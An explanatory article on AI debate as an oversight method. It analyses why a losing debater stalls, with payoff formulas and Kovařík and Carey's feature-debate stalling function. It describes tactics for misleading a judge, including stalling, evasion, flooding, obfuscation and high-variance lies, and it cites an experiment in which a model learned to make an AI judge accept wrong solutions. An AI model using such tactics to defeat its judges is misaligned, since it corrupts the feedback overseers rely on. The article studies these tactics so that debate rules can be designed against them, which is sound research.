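# Stalling in AI Debate: Why a Losing Debater Delays and Which Rules Prevent It

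## How an AI debate is played and how it ends

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Developers can then use the verdict to train the debaters or to choose an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and later research has mostly built on their version.

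Every debate has to end because a judge's time is limited, and the rules usually fix the number of turns in advance. A debater with a wrong answer can therefore stall, which means trying to make the turns run out before the opponent has finished showing why the answer is wrong.

### Why the judge needs two debaters

Most ways of training an AI system rely on people recognising good work. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and can recognise success at others they cannot do themselves, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. On harder tasks they may be able to do neither, and the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but a person may be unable to tell whether it is real, so somebody has to look for flaws in the criticism too. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as the natural end of this chain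 of criticism. The debaters keep criticising each other until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the judge to decide.

Scalable oversight is the general problem of giving accurate feedback to systems whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided. In *Debate update*, a report on debates between human volunteers and contractors, Barnes and Christiano point out that when nobody has the true answer, training tends to reward whatever sounds plausible to the supervisor over what the system believes is best. Debate is supposed to correct for this by giving an opponent a stake in exposing answers that are plausible but false.

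### The rules of the game

The basic game of Irving and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a set number (the round limit).
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

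The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters pick their own answers, so the rules don't require anyone to defend a false one. But experimenters often assign a side to see whether a debater can win with a lie. Here, the honest debater is the one defending the correct answer, and the dishonest debater is the one defending a wrong answer.

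The last step makes the game zero-sum. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines the first debater's payoff as $u_1$, between −1 and 1, and the second's as $u_2 = -u_1$. The payoffs are deliberately opposed because, if the rules rewarded both debaters for appearing honest, they could collude on lies that sound consistent.

The judge's verdict determines the rewards used to train the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which an AI judge voted eight times on each debate over a mathematics problem. If six of the eight votes went to the debater who had proposed the solution, that debater received a reward of 0.75 and its critic received 0.25. The training algorithm then made the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. These payoffs add up to one rather than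 zero, but this doesn't change how to play. After training, the developers can ask for an answer and stop at step 2, because they no longer need the argument.

The scheme depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with a game in which two people see a photograph and argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog, while the judge sees only what they say and at most one pixel that each of them reveals. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. The honest debater draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The dishonest debater can't admit that it is a cat's eye, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. But grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so he needs another lie to explain why there is none there. Because each lie has to fit everything around it, the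 honest debater needs to find only one place where it doesn't.

Whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, as Irving and colleagues say. They ran a test on pictures of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge, which saw six pixels of each picture. With pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit named in advance, the right digit won on 88.9 per cent of the pictures. This is encouraging, but the setting favoured honesty because a debater could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them. In the cat-and-dog game, which they played only informally, Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult. They named the judge's understanding of the debate and the debate's length as the two remaining limitations.

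### Alaska or Bali

A debate's length matters because each statement can overturn the one before it. Irving and colleagues show this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and the judge has no reason to object because there is nothing to compare it to. Bob answers Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so the judge switches back to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge prefers Bali again.

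Bob wins if the limit is two statements, Alice wins if it is three, and Bob wins if it is four. The facts about the destinations and the passport office are the same in all three cases.

Irving and colleagues propose that the debate continue until one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. They reject letting the judge end the debate once the answer seems clear, because the judge may feel certain only because they have not yet heard the next objection. After the second statement, the judge might have felt certain about Bali, having forgotten that the trip needed a passport. After the third, a judge who had never heard of the expedited service might have felt just as certain about Alaska.

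That works if losing debaters resign, but it is hard to see why they would in a game where only winning and losing count. Resigning brings the same payoff as losing at the limit, and playing on leaves some chance that the judge makes a mistake. The limit is therefore likely to end a contested debate. Kovařík and Carey treat the ending as something the designer must choose, like the permitted answers or the payoffs. A debate can stop automatically after N rounds, or a judge can end it once the debaters have nothing relevant left to say. The second option requires the judge to recognise what is relevant, which may be difficult for a judge who has forgotten about passports.

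Asking the judge for an opinion after different statements, as Irving and colleagues suggest, can reveal a debate limit that is too short. If the opinion is still swinging at the end, the debate method isn't working.

### One path through the tree

The case for debate assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater chooses the moves that give the best result against the strongest replies. Debaters can find these moves by reasoning backwards from the end of the debate. In the holiday debate with a limit of four statements, Bob speaks last and can answer Alice's passport objection by pointing to the expedited passport. Looking ahead, Alice sees that her objection will fail. If she has no better objection to Bali, Alaska is a losing answer and she should not open with it. The reply Bob could make in the fourth statement therefore gives Alice a reason to name the best destination in the first.

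With a limit of three, the same reasoning fails because the debate ends before Bob can mention the expedited service. Alaska is therefore a good opening. A debater has an incentive to begin with the right answer only if the debate is long enough for the decisive reply.

Irving and colleagues put this in the language of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that outputs 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. In a debate of two statements on a question $q$, with Alice saying $x$ and Bob replying $y$, Alice can force a win exactly when

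$$\exists x\, \forall y \;\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, when she has some statement that survives every possible reply. Each additional turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the front of the formula, and with it the reach of the judge grows. Alone, the algorithm can settle only problems that it can solve quickly itself. With a single AI system offering it a solution to check, it can settle problems whose solutions are quick to verify. If the number of statements may grow in step with the size of the question (polynomially, in the technical sense), optimal play lets the same judge settle every problem in PSPACE. This is the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy rather than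 a forecast.

The result is surprising because the judge reads so little. The debaters' possible statements and replies form a branching tree. If each turn offered ten sensible options, a debate of six statements could go a million different ways, and the judge would see only one of them.

The game of Go shows why one can be enough. A novice has no idea whether a champion's opening move is good, and the full reason why it is good lies in an astronomically large tree of continuations. But the novice can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. If both played as well as possible, the loser already tried the most promising line of resistance, and the branches that nobody played would have turned out no better for that side. So the single game is evidence about the whole tree. In the same way, a debate between strong opponents can skip the beaches of Bali and the summer temperatures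 in Alaska and follow only the most contested point. (This is also why Irving and colleagues would have Alice lose if she answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii.)

The inference can fail in two ways. If the loser overlooked a better reply, the judge learns more about the players than about the question. The path also has to reach a point that the judge can score. A novice who watches the first forty moves of a professional Go game learns very little about who is winning, and some games last longer than any practical debate could follow.

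### How long debates are in practice

At the end of 2026, debate is still experimental. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (November 2026) describe it as a proposed training protocol "hoped to produce more aligned models". They complain that earlier theory mostly analysed the game and ignored how models would learn from it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) tried to set out what a developer would need to show to call a debate-trained system safe, and concluded that nobody could yet make that argument convincingly.

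Experiments have become more realistic, and their debates are short. Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer one solution and the critic one critique, with one rebuttal in some versions, and limited critiques and rebuttals to 150 words. The AI judge stayed reliable for much longer when the model trained against a critic. Without one, the model soon learned to make the judge accept wrong solutions. The word limit was essential because the judge favored longer critiques. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that 150 words are not always enough for a critic to explain a real error properly.

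Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, allowed three turns per debater and asked for no more than 100 words in each. A debater with something to hide would have to avoid exposure for only those three turns. People who read these debates were correct 41.3 per cent of the time beforehand and 57.6 per cent afterwards, while most of the AI judges made no comparable gain. Carro and colleagues call debate a promising training protocol and say the exploitation of judges remains an open problem.

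### Stalling and the default verdict

A debater stalls by making moves that serve mainly to keep the opponent from completing a refutation before the debate ends. A refutation here is a reply that shows the judge, within the debate's limit, that a claim is false. Kovařík and Carey list the incentive to "stall to prevent losing" among the features of practical debates that a theory should capture.

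The holiday debate shows this if the limit is five statements, so that Alice speaks third and fifth. If she raises the passport in the third statement, Bob can mention the expedited service in the fourth. So she uses the third statement to ask what the judge means by a holiday, and saves the passport for the fifth. Bob could refute the passport objection in one sentence, but he has no turn left. He could have answered it in advance in the fourth statement if he had guessed that it was coming.

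Whether this helps Alice depends on the default verdict, meaning which side the rules or the judge's leaning favor if the debate reaches its limit with the dispute unresolved. The basic game has no special rule for this, so the judge must still choose a side, and will probably choose the one whose last point stands unanswered, which here is Alice's. Buhl and colleagues describe classic versions of debate that set the default more openly. In these, a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses, so an argument that nobody refutes in time counts as sound. If the judge instead treated every unfinished dispute as a loss for the side that raised the last new point, Alice would have no reason to delay bringing up the passport.

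Three other tactics resemble stalling, and a debater may well combine them with it. Evasion means refusing to give a precise answer. Barnes and Christiano saw dishonest debaters do this to steer attention away from the weak parts of their case, and it can mislead a judge even when plenty of turns remain. Flooding means making many weak points at once. It works on a judge who counts every unanswered point as a success, although under the rules of Irving and colleagues one exposed flaw should be enough to defeat the debater. Obfuscation means making a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate, so extra turns would not by themselves produce a refutation.

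## Why a losing debater gains from delay

A debater can be on course to lose even while the judge favors her. Suppose Alice defends a thirty-step proof with a mistake in step 17. The proof looks sound to the judge, who would name her the winner if the debate stopped now. Bob has found the mistake, but he needs four turns to explain it. Alice is an exposed leader, a debater who is ahead but will lose if her opponent gets enough turns.

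"Losing" can also mean trailing, which is when the judge would choose the opponent if the debate stopped now. A trailing debater may still be right. Bob, for example, trails until he has explained step 17, so he has a good reason to need more time.

A trailing debater wants the debate to continue, but a leader who could still be overtaken wants it to end. Similarly, a football team that is a goal down hopes for more stoppage time, while its opponents run down the clock by keeping the ball near the corner flag.

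### Fixed and extendable limits

Under a fixed turn limit, a debater who is ahead has reason to stall if her opponent could still expose a flaw in her argument. If Bob needs all four of his remaining turns to show that step 17 is wrong, Alice can avoid defending it by wasting just one of them. She might dispute a definition that Bob can't leave unsettled, or misread his last statement so that he has to repeat it.

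When a debate has a fixed number of turns, a losing debater usually gains nothing by stalling, because the turns will run out with the judge still against him. The exception is a debater who is saving a point for the final turn. In the five-statement holiday debate, Alice saves the passport for her last statement and trails until then.

Now suppose that either debater can ask for more turns and that the debate ends only when neither wants to go on. If Alice wastes turns, Bob will ask for replacements, so the best she can do is persuade him or the judge that there is nothing left to discuss. But once Bob has used those turns to explain step 17, Alice is losing, and she has a reason to keep asking for more turns to put off the verdict.

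If the judge decides whether to extend the debate, a leader who could still lose will insist that the question is settled, and the trailing debater will insist that it isn't. An honest trailing debater would also ask for more time, so the judge learns very little from the request alone.

### What a delay is worth

Delay can help a losing debater win in two ways. The debate may reach its limit before the opponent finishes the refutation, and the default verdict may then go to the staller. The opponent or the judge may also make a mistake in the extra time.

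Consider the default verdict first, and suppose that nobody makes mistakes. If the exchange finishes, the opponent refutes the staller for certain. Let $q$ be the chance that it doesn't finish, and let $r$ be the chance that the default verdict then favours the staller. The staller wins only if both things happen, so

$$P(\text{win by stalling}) = qr.$$

A debater who concedes never wins, so stalling is better whenever $q$ and $r$ are both above zero. If the exchange has a one-in-ten chance of not finishing and the judge would then side with the staller three times in ten, stalling wins 3 per cent of the time. Stalling is still better if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, because its average payoff is then $2qr - 1$, or −0.94 in this example, against −1 for conceding.

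The value of $r$ depends on the debater's standing with the judge. An exposed leader whom the judge already believes might have $r = 0.8$, and a trailing debater might have $r = 0.1$. If each has a 30 per cent chance of keeping the exchange from finishing, the exposed leader wins 24 per cent of the time and the trailing debater wins 3 per cent.

Mistakes add a second term. Let $e$ be the chance that the staller wins even though the exchange finishes, because the opponent fumbles the refutation or the judge fails to follow it. Then

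$$P(\text{win by stalling}) = qr + (1-q)e.$$

If the opponent can always extend the limit, $q$ is zero and only $e$ remains. A trailing debater who asks for more turns is relying on $e$. If each further exchange carries a 2 per cent chance of a mistake that decides the debate in the staller's favour, the staller wins 18 per cent of the time after ten exchanges and 64 per cent of the time after fifty. These figures overstate the staller's chances by assuming that the staller makes no decisive mistakes, but a debater who is already losing has little to fear from making one.

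Judges may make more mistakes in longer debates. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may be unable to follow a long debate even when each step is easy to check. They imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, such a judge can still reach the right verdict, just as a novice can score a finished game of Go. But they think people judging this way may be weaker or more prone to error. A stalling debater could exploit this by putting forty statements between a claim and its refutation.

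The calculation applies to a debater who has already lost, so it does not establish that a debater should choose a false answer in order to stall. Suppose that two evenly matched debaters would each win half the time if both gave the correct answer. A debater who gives a wrong answer and plans to stall does better only if $qr$ exceeds one half (again leaving mistakes aside). This strategy wins 3 per cent of the time with $q = 0.1$ and $r = 0.3$, but 54 per cent of the time with $q = 0.9$ and $r = 0.6$, in which case debate rewards lying.

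The milder case still matters for training. Debaters will sometimes defend wrong answers because they are mistaken or because an experimenter has assigned them that side. At the lower figures, a debater in a thousand such debates would win about thirty by stalling and none by conceding. A training process that rewards only wins could therefore reinforce stalling, even when it gives debaters no incentive to choose wrong answers.

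### Gambling when behind

A trailing debater can also gain by making the result less predictable. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight. Irving and colleagues point out that this worsens the player's expected final score but improves the chance of winning. Suppose quiet play is certain to lose by five points, while a fight has a 20 per cent chance of winning by ten and an 80 per cent chance of losing by thirty. The fight lowers the expected score by 17 points, but it is the right choice if only the win counts.

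Irving and colleagues expect the same behaviour in debates that end in a simple win or loss. It can be useful, since a losing debater may look for a subtle argument that has a small chance of being both important and correct. But a misleading claim or a lie can also raise the variance of the outcome, and the debater has the same incentive to use one.

Stalling differs from increasing the variance of the outcome, although one move can do both. A bold lie in the final statement is a gamble that delays nothing. A debater who is ahead but could still be refuted may fill the remaining turns with harmless questions. This delays the refutation without gambling, because she is trying to preserve the judge's current opinion. A trailing debater who opens a complicated side dispute does both, because the dispute uses up turns and may confuse the judge or the opponent.

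Kovařík and Carey expect that a losing player will sometimes use this last tactic, complicating the debate on purpose to increase the variance of the outcome, as people do in Go. They list this among the effects of imperfect debaters, which makes sense because a complication creates no new chance of winning against an opponent who always finds the best reply, unless it also uses up time that the opponent needs. To study debaters of unequal strength, they suggest running the same debating algorithm with different computing budgets, so that one debater might explore many more possible continuations than the other before each move. An experimenter could then measure how much a complication helps against opponents of different strengths.

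Irving and colleagues suggest a graded score as a remedy. The judge gives Alice a number $a$ between −1 and 1, and Bob receives $-a$. Suppose an honest defence of a weak position would earn Alice −0.4, while a misleading argument has a 20 per cent chance of earning 0.5 and otherwise earns −0.9. The misleading argument averages −0.62, so Alice should avoid it, although she would have used it under a win-or-lose rule. A graded score penalises moves that raise the variance and lower the average.

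The judge has to supply more information under this scheme, and Irving and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to ask people for such scores. They note that noisy verdicts can partly replace the scores. If a judge would side with Alice on 30 per cent of repeated readings, her average reward already reflects how convincing she was. The Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues used eight votes per debate, which produced graded rewards of this sort.

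Graded scores are much less effective at deterring an exposed leader from stalling, because delay raises her average score. Suppose Alice receives −1 if Bob completes his refutation and 0.2 if the debate ends with the judge leaning slightly her way. If stalling has a 30 per cent chance of preventing Bob from finishing, it earns her −0.64 on average, which is better than the −1 she would receive after the refutation. She has a reason to concede only if an early concession earns more than losing the full exchange. If conceding earned −0.5, she would do better to concede than to stall with a 30 per cent chance of success. With a 50 per cent chance, stalling would earn −0.4 on average and again be the better choice.

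In Kovařík and Carey's model, too, a dishonest debater can gain from stalling. The model rewards each debater according to how close the judge's final belief is to that debater's answer.

### Who keeps an argument going

Economists have studied a related contest in which each side decides how long to continue. *The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2012) models a political campaign in which two parties pay to provide information to voters. Voters keep receiving information until both parties stop paying for it, and then choose a policy.

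An early draft with the same title, Pesendorfer (2006), works through a simple version with two advocates and one voter. One advocate has the correct position, but nobody knows which. The voter starts at even odds and, when the information stops, chooses the advocate who seems more likely to be right. An advocate receives 1 for winning and 0 for losing, minus an amount that grows with the time spent providing information.

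The evidence accumulates as a running total

$$X_t = \mu t + Z_t,$$

where $Z_t$ is random noise. The drift $\mu$ is ½ if the first advocate is right and −½ if the second is. The voter's probability that the first advocate is right is then

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-X_t}}.$$

When $p_t$ is below one half, the first advocate is trailing and would lose if the campaign stopped. Each advocate chooses a point at which to give up. Suppose the first gives up when $p_t$ falls to 0.3 and the second gives up when it rises to 0.6. If the belief starts at 0.5, it is twice as far from 0.3 as from 0.6, so it reaches 0.6 first two times out of three. The first advocate wins more often because he is willing to fall further behind before he quits.

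In this model the trailing advocate keeps the campaign going. Pesendorfer assumes this in the simple version and justifies it afterwards. The chance of winning depends on the two quitting points, not on how quickly the belief moves between them, so a leader who paid for extra information would add to his costs without improving his chances. The same strategies therefore remain an equilibrium when the leader is also free to pay, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the draft, there might be other equilibria too if the voter learned faster when both advocates paid at once.

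An advocate with a higher penalty for continuing gives up sooner, and his opponent then holds out for longer. With any positive penalty, an advocate who never quit would face an unlimited expected loss. As the penalty approaches zero, he quits only when the evidence against him is nearly conclusive. An AI debater whose reward depends only on the verdict faces no penalty for making another statement, so the model gives us no reason to expect it to resign.

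A laboratory experiment supports the part of the theory about costs. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey had people play a closely related game, in which two adversaries could spend resources on public evidence to sway a decision maker. Players bought more evidence when their own cost was low and when their adversary's cost was high. They made mistakes about 15 per cent of the time and learned little over 40 matches. Buying too much evidence was more common than buying too little, with error rates of 39 and 8 per cent respectively. People may therefore prolong a contest even when continuing costs more than it is worth, though the experiment tested people spending money, not AI systems producing text.

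The model only partly applies to stalling in AI debate. Its advocates decide whether to provide information but can't choose its content, and the evidence is unbiased, whereas a staller in an AI debate picks a statement because it is useless or misleading. The model also has no round limit, so nobody can win by stalling until the rounds run out. It describes a trailing debater in an extendable debate fairly well, but it leaves out a debater who is ahead but vulnerable and is waiting for a fixed limit to end the debate.

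Pesendorfer's version with an informed advocate is closer to a debate in which one side knows that it is wrong. The defendant knows whether he is guilty, but the prosecutor and the jury don't. In the equilibrium that Pesendorfer examines, an innocent defendant never gives up. A guilty one continues until the jury's belief in his innocence falls to a certain level. After that he gives up at random, at a rate that exactly offsets any further evidence of guilt. As long as the defendant continues, the jury's belief never falls below that level, because a guilty defendant would often have quit by then.

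A defendant's persistence is evidence of innocence here only because continuing to talk is a burden. If it weren't, a guilty defendant would have no reason to quit, and the jury could learn nothing from his staying. An AI or human judge should therefore give a debater no credit for refusing to back down, unless the rules make it a burden to continue.

### When delay gains nothing

Delay stops helping a losing debater once the opponent has completed the refutation and the judge has understood it. Under a fixed limit, the remaining turns can't undo the refutation unless the staller has a real reply or the judge becomes confused. In some debates, one can calculate that a trailing debater can no longer catch up. Kovařík and Carey consider the case in which each point is independent evidence and both debaters use their strongest points first. The effects of the points then add up when measured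 on the logarithm of the odds. If the trailing debater's latest point moved the judge by two units and three turns remain, those turns can add at most six, so a debater who needs ten to change the verdict gains nothing by using them.

A debater also gains nothing by stalling if an unfinished debate counts against them, so that $r$ is zero. This is hard to arrange because one debater's loss is the other's win. A rule that always decides unfinished debates against Alice gives Bob a reason to stall whenever he is about to lose. Calling every unfinished debate a draw still gives the losing debater a reason to stall, because a draw is better than a loss. The rule has to give the loss to whoever caused the delay, and the judge must be able to tell who that was.

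In the remaining case, there is time for every necessary reply, so $q$ is zero. Kovařík and Carey prove a version of this for a simplified debate in which each turn reveals one fact and the judge draws the correct conclusion from the facts revealed. If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, either debater can reveal all of them without help, so the opponent cannot keep any of them from the judge by wasting his turns.

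That guarantee depends on counting the necessary replies before the debate begins. In an ordinary argument the count can grow, because a debater can raise an objection that takes one sentence to state and several turns to answer.

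## A formal model of a stalling move

In the March 2021 revision of their paper, Kovařík and Carey give a model, which they call feature debate, that can be used to count the extra replies. Stalling can win even in this model, which is much simpler than a real argument because the debaters can only state individual facts, nobody lies, and the judge never reasons incorrectly from those facts.

### Feature debate

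A world in this model is an infinite list of features, $w = (w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots)$, each a number between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole list. The judge can't see any of it but knows how likely each possible world is. The answer to the question is the value of some function $f(w)$, which also lies between 0 and 1. For example, $f(w)$ might be a rating of Bali as a holiday destination, calculated by averaging four features, its weather, beaches, food and hotels.

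Each debater first answers with a number between 0 and 1. They then take turns, in an order chosen at random, and on each turn a debater reveals one feature that nobody has revealed yet. A round consists of one turn each, so a debate of $N$ rounds contains $2N$ arguments, which is as many as the judge has patience for. The judge's final estimate is

$$\hat f = \mathbf{E}\,[\,f \mid \text{the revealed features}\,],$$

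the average value of $f$ over all the worlds that fit what the debaters have revealed.

The debaters' payoffs depend on how close their answers are to this estimate. If Alice answers $a$ and Bob answers $b$, Bob receives

$$u_B = |\hat f - a| - |\hat f - b|,$$

and Alice receives $-u_B$. When Bob answers 1 and Alice answers 0, Bob's payoff is $2\hat f - 1$. He comes out ahead if the estimate is above one half, and gains more the higher it is.

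Kovařík and Carey leave out lying because the judge can check one feature per debate. If Alice misreported a feature, Bob would point to it, the judge would check it, and Alice would receive a penalty. Their judge updates correctly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but naively treats the revealed features as if they had turned up by chance. If Alice talks only about hotel towels, this judge does not suspect, as a warier one might, that she has nothing better.

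When the debaters give different answers, one wants the estimate to go up and the other wants it to go down. If both play as well as possible, the final estimate is predictable, though it may depend on who speaks last. Let $L$ be the final estimate when the debater pushing it down speaks last, and $H$ the final estimate when the debater pushing it up does. Speaking last never hurts in this model, so $L \le H$. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those between $L$ and $H$. Against an opponent whose answer is in that range, an answer outside it loses, on average, half its distance from the range. For example, a debater who answers 0.2 below $L$ loses 0.1 on average.

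The debaters therefore have a reason to give whatever answer the judge will believe at the end of the debate. That answer is true only if the debate is long enough to convince the judge of the truth.

### How many rounds are enough

Proposition 9 in the paper shows that if $f$ depends on at most $N$ features, a debate of $N$ rounds has zero error, where error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, so $L = H = f(w)$, and the true answer is the only good one.

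By Proposition 10, one extra feature can ruin the result. If $f$ depends on $N+1$ features, there are questions for which the error is 1 in the worst world, which is as large as an error can be. There are also questions for which it is ½ on average. In short,

$$\text{at most } N \text{ relevant features} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{error} = 0,$$
$$N+1 \text{ relevant features} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{error can be } 1.$$

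A conjunction, a claim that several things are all true, produces the error of 1. Suppose the debate has four rounds and the question is whether five features all equal exactly 1. They do, so the right answer is 1. Bob reveals four of them, while Alice spends her turns on features irrelevant to the question. The judge assumes that each feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the probability that an unrevealed feature equals exactly 1 is zero. The judge therefore remains certain that the fifth feature is below 1 and estimates the answer as 0. In a fifth round, Bob could reveal that feature and move the estimate from 0 to 1 in a single turn.

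The average error of ½ comes from an exclusive-or question, which asks whether an odd number of features equal 1 when each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. As long as one relevant feature stays hidden, the count is as likely to be odd as even, so the judge stays at ½ until the last one is revealed. A debate that is one round too short therefore leaves ½ as the only good answer, although the truth is always 0 or 1. Kovařík and Carey also describe a more dramatic variant, in which the judge expects almost every feature to be 0 but all of them are 1. Each relevant disclosure then swings the judge from near certainty of one answer to near certainty of the other.

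In these examples, Alice can defeat the conjunction or keep an exclusive-or question open just by not revealing the features Bob needs. But in the paper's model, stalling requires her to make a move that creates new work for Bob.

### The stalling function

The move needs two features that did not previously matter to the question, here called $x$ and $y$. Kovařík and Carey define

$$S(x,y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = 1 \text{ and } y \neq 1,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

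and replace the original question $f$ with

$$f'(w) = f(w)\, S(x,y).$$

Here $x = 1$ is an unlikely problem and $y = 1$ is an equally unlikely fix. In the holiday debate, $x = 1$ could mean that the ordinary passport service is too slow for the trip, and $y = 1$ that there is an expedited service that is fast enough. Bali's rating becomes 0 if the ordinary service is too slow and there is no such expedited service. Otherwise, Bali keeps its rating.

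Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.001 to the problem and 0.001 to the fix. Before anyone mentions passports, the chance of a problem without a fix is about 0.001, so the judge's estimate is almost the same as it would be without $S$. Then Alice reveals that $x = 1$. Bali is now worthless unless there is a fix, so the estimate falls to a thousandth of its previous value. Bob then reveals that $y = 1$, and the estimate returns to where it was. Each debater has used one turn, and the judge has learned nothing more about the weather or the beaches.

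In the paper's version, $x$ and $y$ are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the judge assigns probability 0 to the exact value 1. The possible problem therefore has no effect on the judge's initial estimate, and Alice's disclosure lowers that estimate to 0.

This works only if the judge thinks a fix is unlikely. If the judge believed that nine in ten passport problems could be fixed, Alice's disclosure would lower the estimate by only a tenth, and Bob could ignore it and keep talking about the beaches.

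Alice's statement that the ordinary service is too slow is also true and relevant, so a rule against lies or irrelevant remarks would not prohibit it. The judge reacts sensibly given what the judge knows. Alice's move counts as stalling because she knows that the expedited service exists, and so knows that her objection will fail if Bob has time to reply.

### More problems and longer replies

The paper strengthens the stalling function in two ways. Alice can have $d$ separate problems, each with its own fix, in which case $f$ is multiplied by $d$ stalling functions. Or a fix can consist of $k$ facts which all have to hold,

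$$S(x,\; y_1 \wedge y_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge y_k),$$

so that Bob needs $k$ turns to answer one turn of Alice's. The two versions can also occur together.

In this example, the Bali question has $K = 4$ relevant features, $d = 3$ problems and $k = 2$ replies to each problem. The judge initially thinks each of the four ratings could be anything from 0 to 1. In fact weather, beaches, food and hotels all score 1, so the right answer is 1, which Bob defends. Alice defends 0. Her three problems and their fixes are as follows.

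- The ordinary passport service is too slow. There is an expedited service, and it has an appointment free.
- The trip requires a vaccination. A nearby clinic has the vaccine, and it takes effect before departure.
- The usual flight is full. Another airline flies the route, and it still has seats.

Without these problems, the debate would be easy for Bob. The judge's estimate starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.125 with each rating Bob reveals, so it reaches 1 after four turns.

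With the problems in play, Alice can reveal all three in her first three turns. The estimate is 0 while any of them lacks a complete fix, so Bob needs $3 \times 2 = 6$ turns merely to remove the damage. He needs four more for the ratings. His total is

$$K + dk = 4 + 3 \times 2 = 10.$$

Ten turns are enough for Bob, whatever Alice does. Once he has revealed the four ratings and the six facts that make up the fixes, $f'$ equals 1 whether or not the problems are real, and nothing Alice reveals afterwards can change that. Proposition 9 alone would give 13 rounds, because $f'$ depends on 13 features (four ratings, three problems and six facts), but Bob doesn't need to reveal the three problems. He can't bring the estimate to 1 in fewer than ten turns, because leaving out one rating lowers it by 0.125 and leaving out part of a fix lowers it to 0.

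The table gives the judge's final estimate when both debaters play as well as possible.

| Rounds | Without the three problems | With the three problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

A limit of four rounds would have been perfect for the original question. With the problems added, the same limit leaves the judge at 0, further from the truth than the 0.5 the judge believed before the debate. Since $L$ and $H$ are both 0 under this limit, 0 becomes the best answer for Bob as well, so a debater who cares only about the payoff will abandon the correct answer before the argument begins.

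If Bob only needs the judge to favor his side, he needs seven rounds, compared with one if there were no problems.

More rounds help Bob here because Alice has only three problems. If she had an unlimited supply and each needed two replies, she could add a new problem every round while Bob half-fixed one, so he would fall further behind the longer the debate lasted. If each problem needed only one reply and Bob spoke last, he could keep up with her but would never have a turn left to discuss the weather, so the judge would end at 0.5, where they started.

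### When the dishonest debater speaks last

Bob can't reply to an objection that Alice raises in the final turn, but in feature debate he can answer it beforehand. If he reveals early that an expedited passport service exists and has an appointment free, the passport problem can no longer affect the estimate, so Alice gains nothing by raising it. Ten rounds are therefore enough in either speaking order.

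But Bob has to deal with problems before Alice raises them. If he waits, she can save the vaccination for her last turn and win even a hundred-round debate. Waiting is also unsafe when Bob has the last turn, because a complete reply takes two turns and he has only one left after Alice's final objection. He needs to have made at least half of the reply by then.

Bob can prepare this way because in the model he can see every feature and how each affects the question. In an ordinary argument, he would have to guess what Alice was saving, and he would use turns answering problems she might never raise.

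Even if Bob foresees every problem Alice could raise, there may be too many for him to answer in advance. Suppose Alice has twenty problems, each needing a separate reply, and the debate lasts ten rounds. If Bob speaks last, he can answer each problem as she raises it, and the judge finishes at 0.5. If Alice speaks last, Bob can answer at most ten of the twenty before her final turn. She then raises one he hasn't answered, and the judge finishes at 0.

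### Reversing the order as a test

This difference between speaking orders is something an experimenter can measure. Corollary 11 in the paper concerns two debaters whose answers both lie in the best range, from $L$ to $H$. Whoever speaks second gains the distance between the two answers, and whoever speaks first loses the same amount. The advantage can be as large as

$$\delta = H - L.$$

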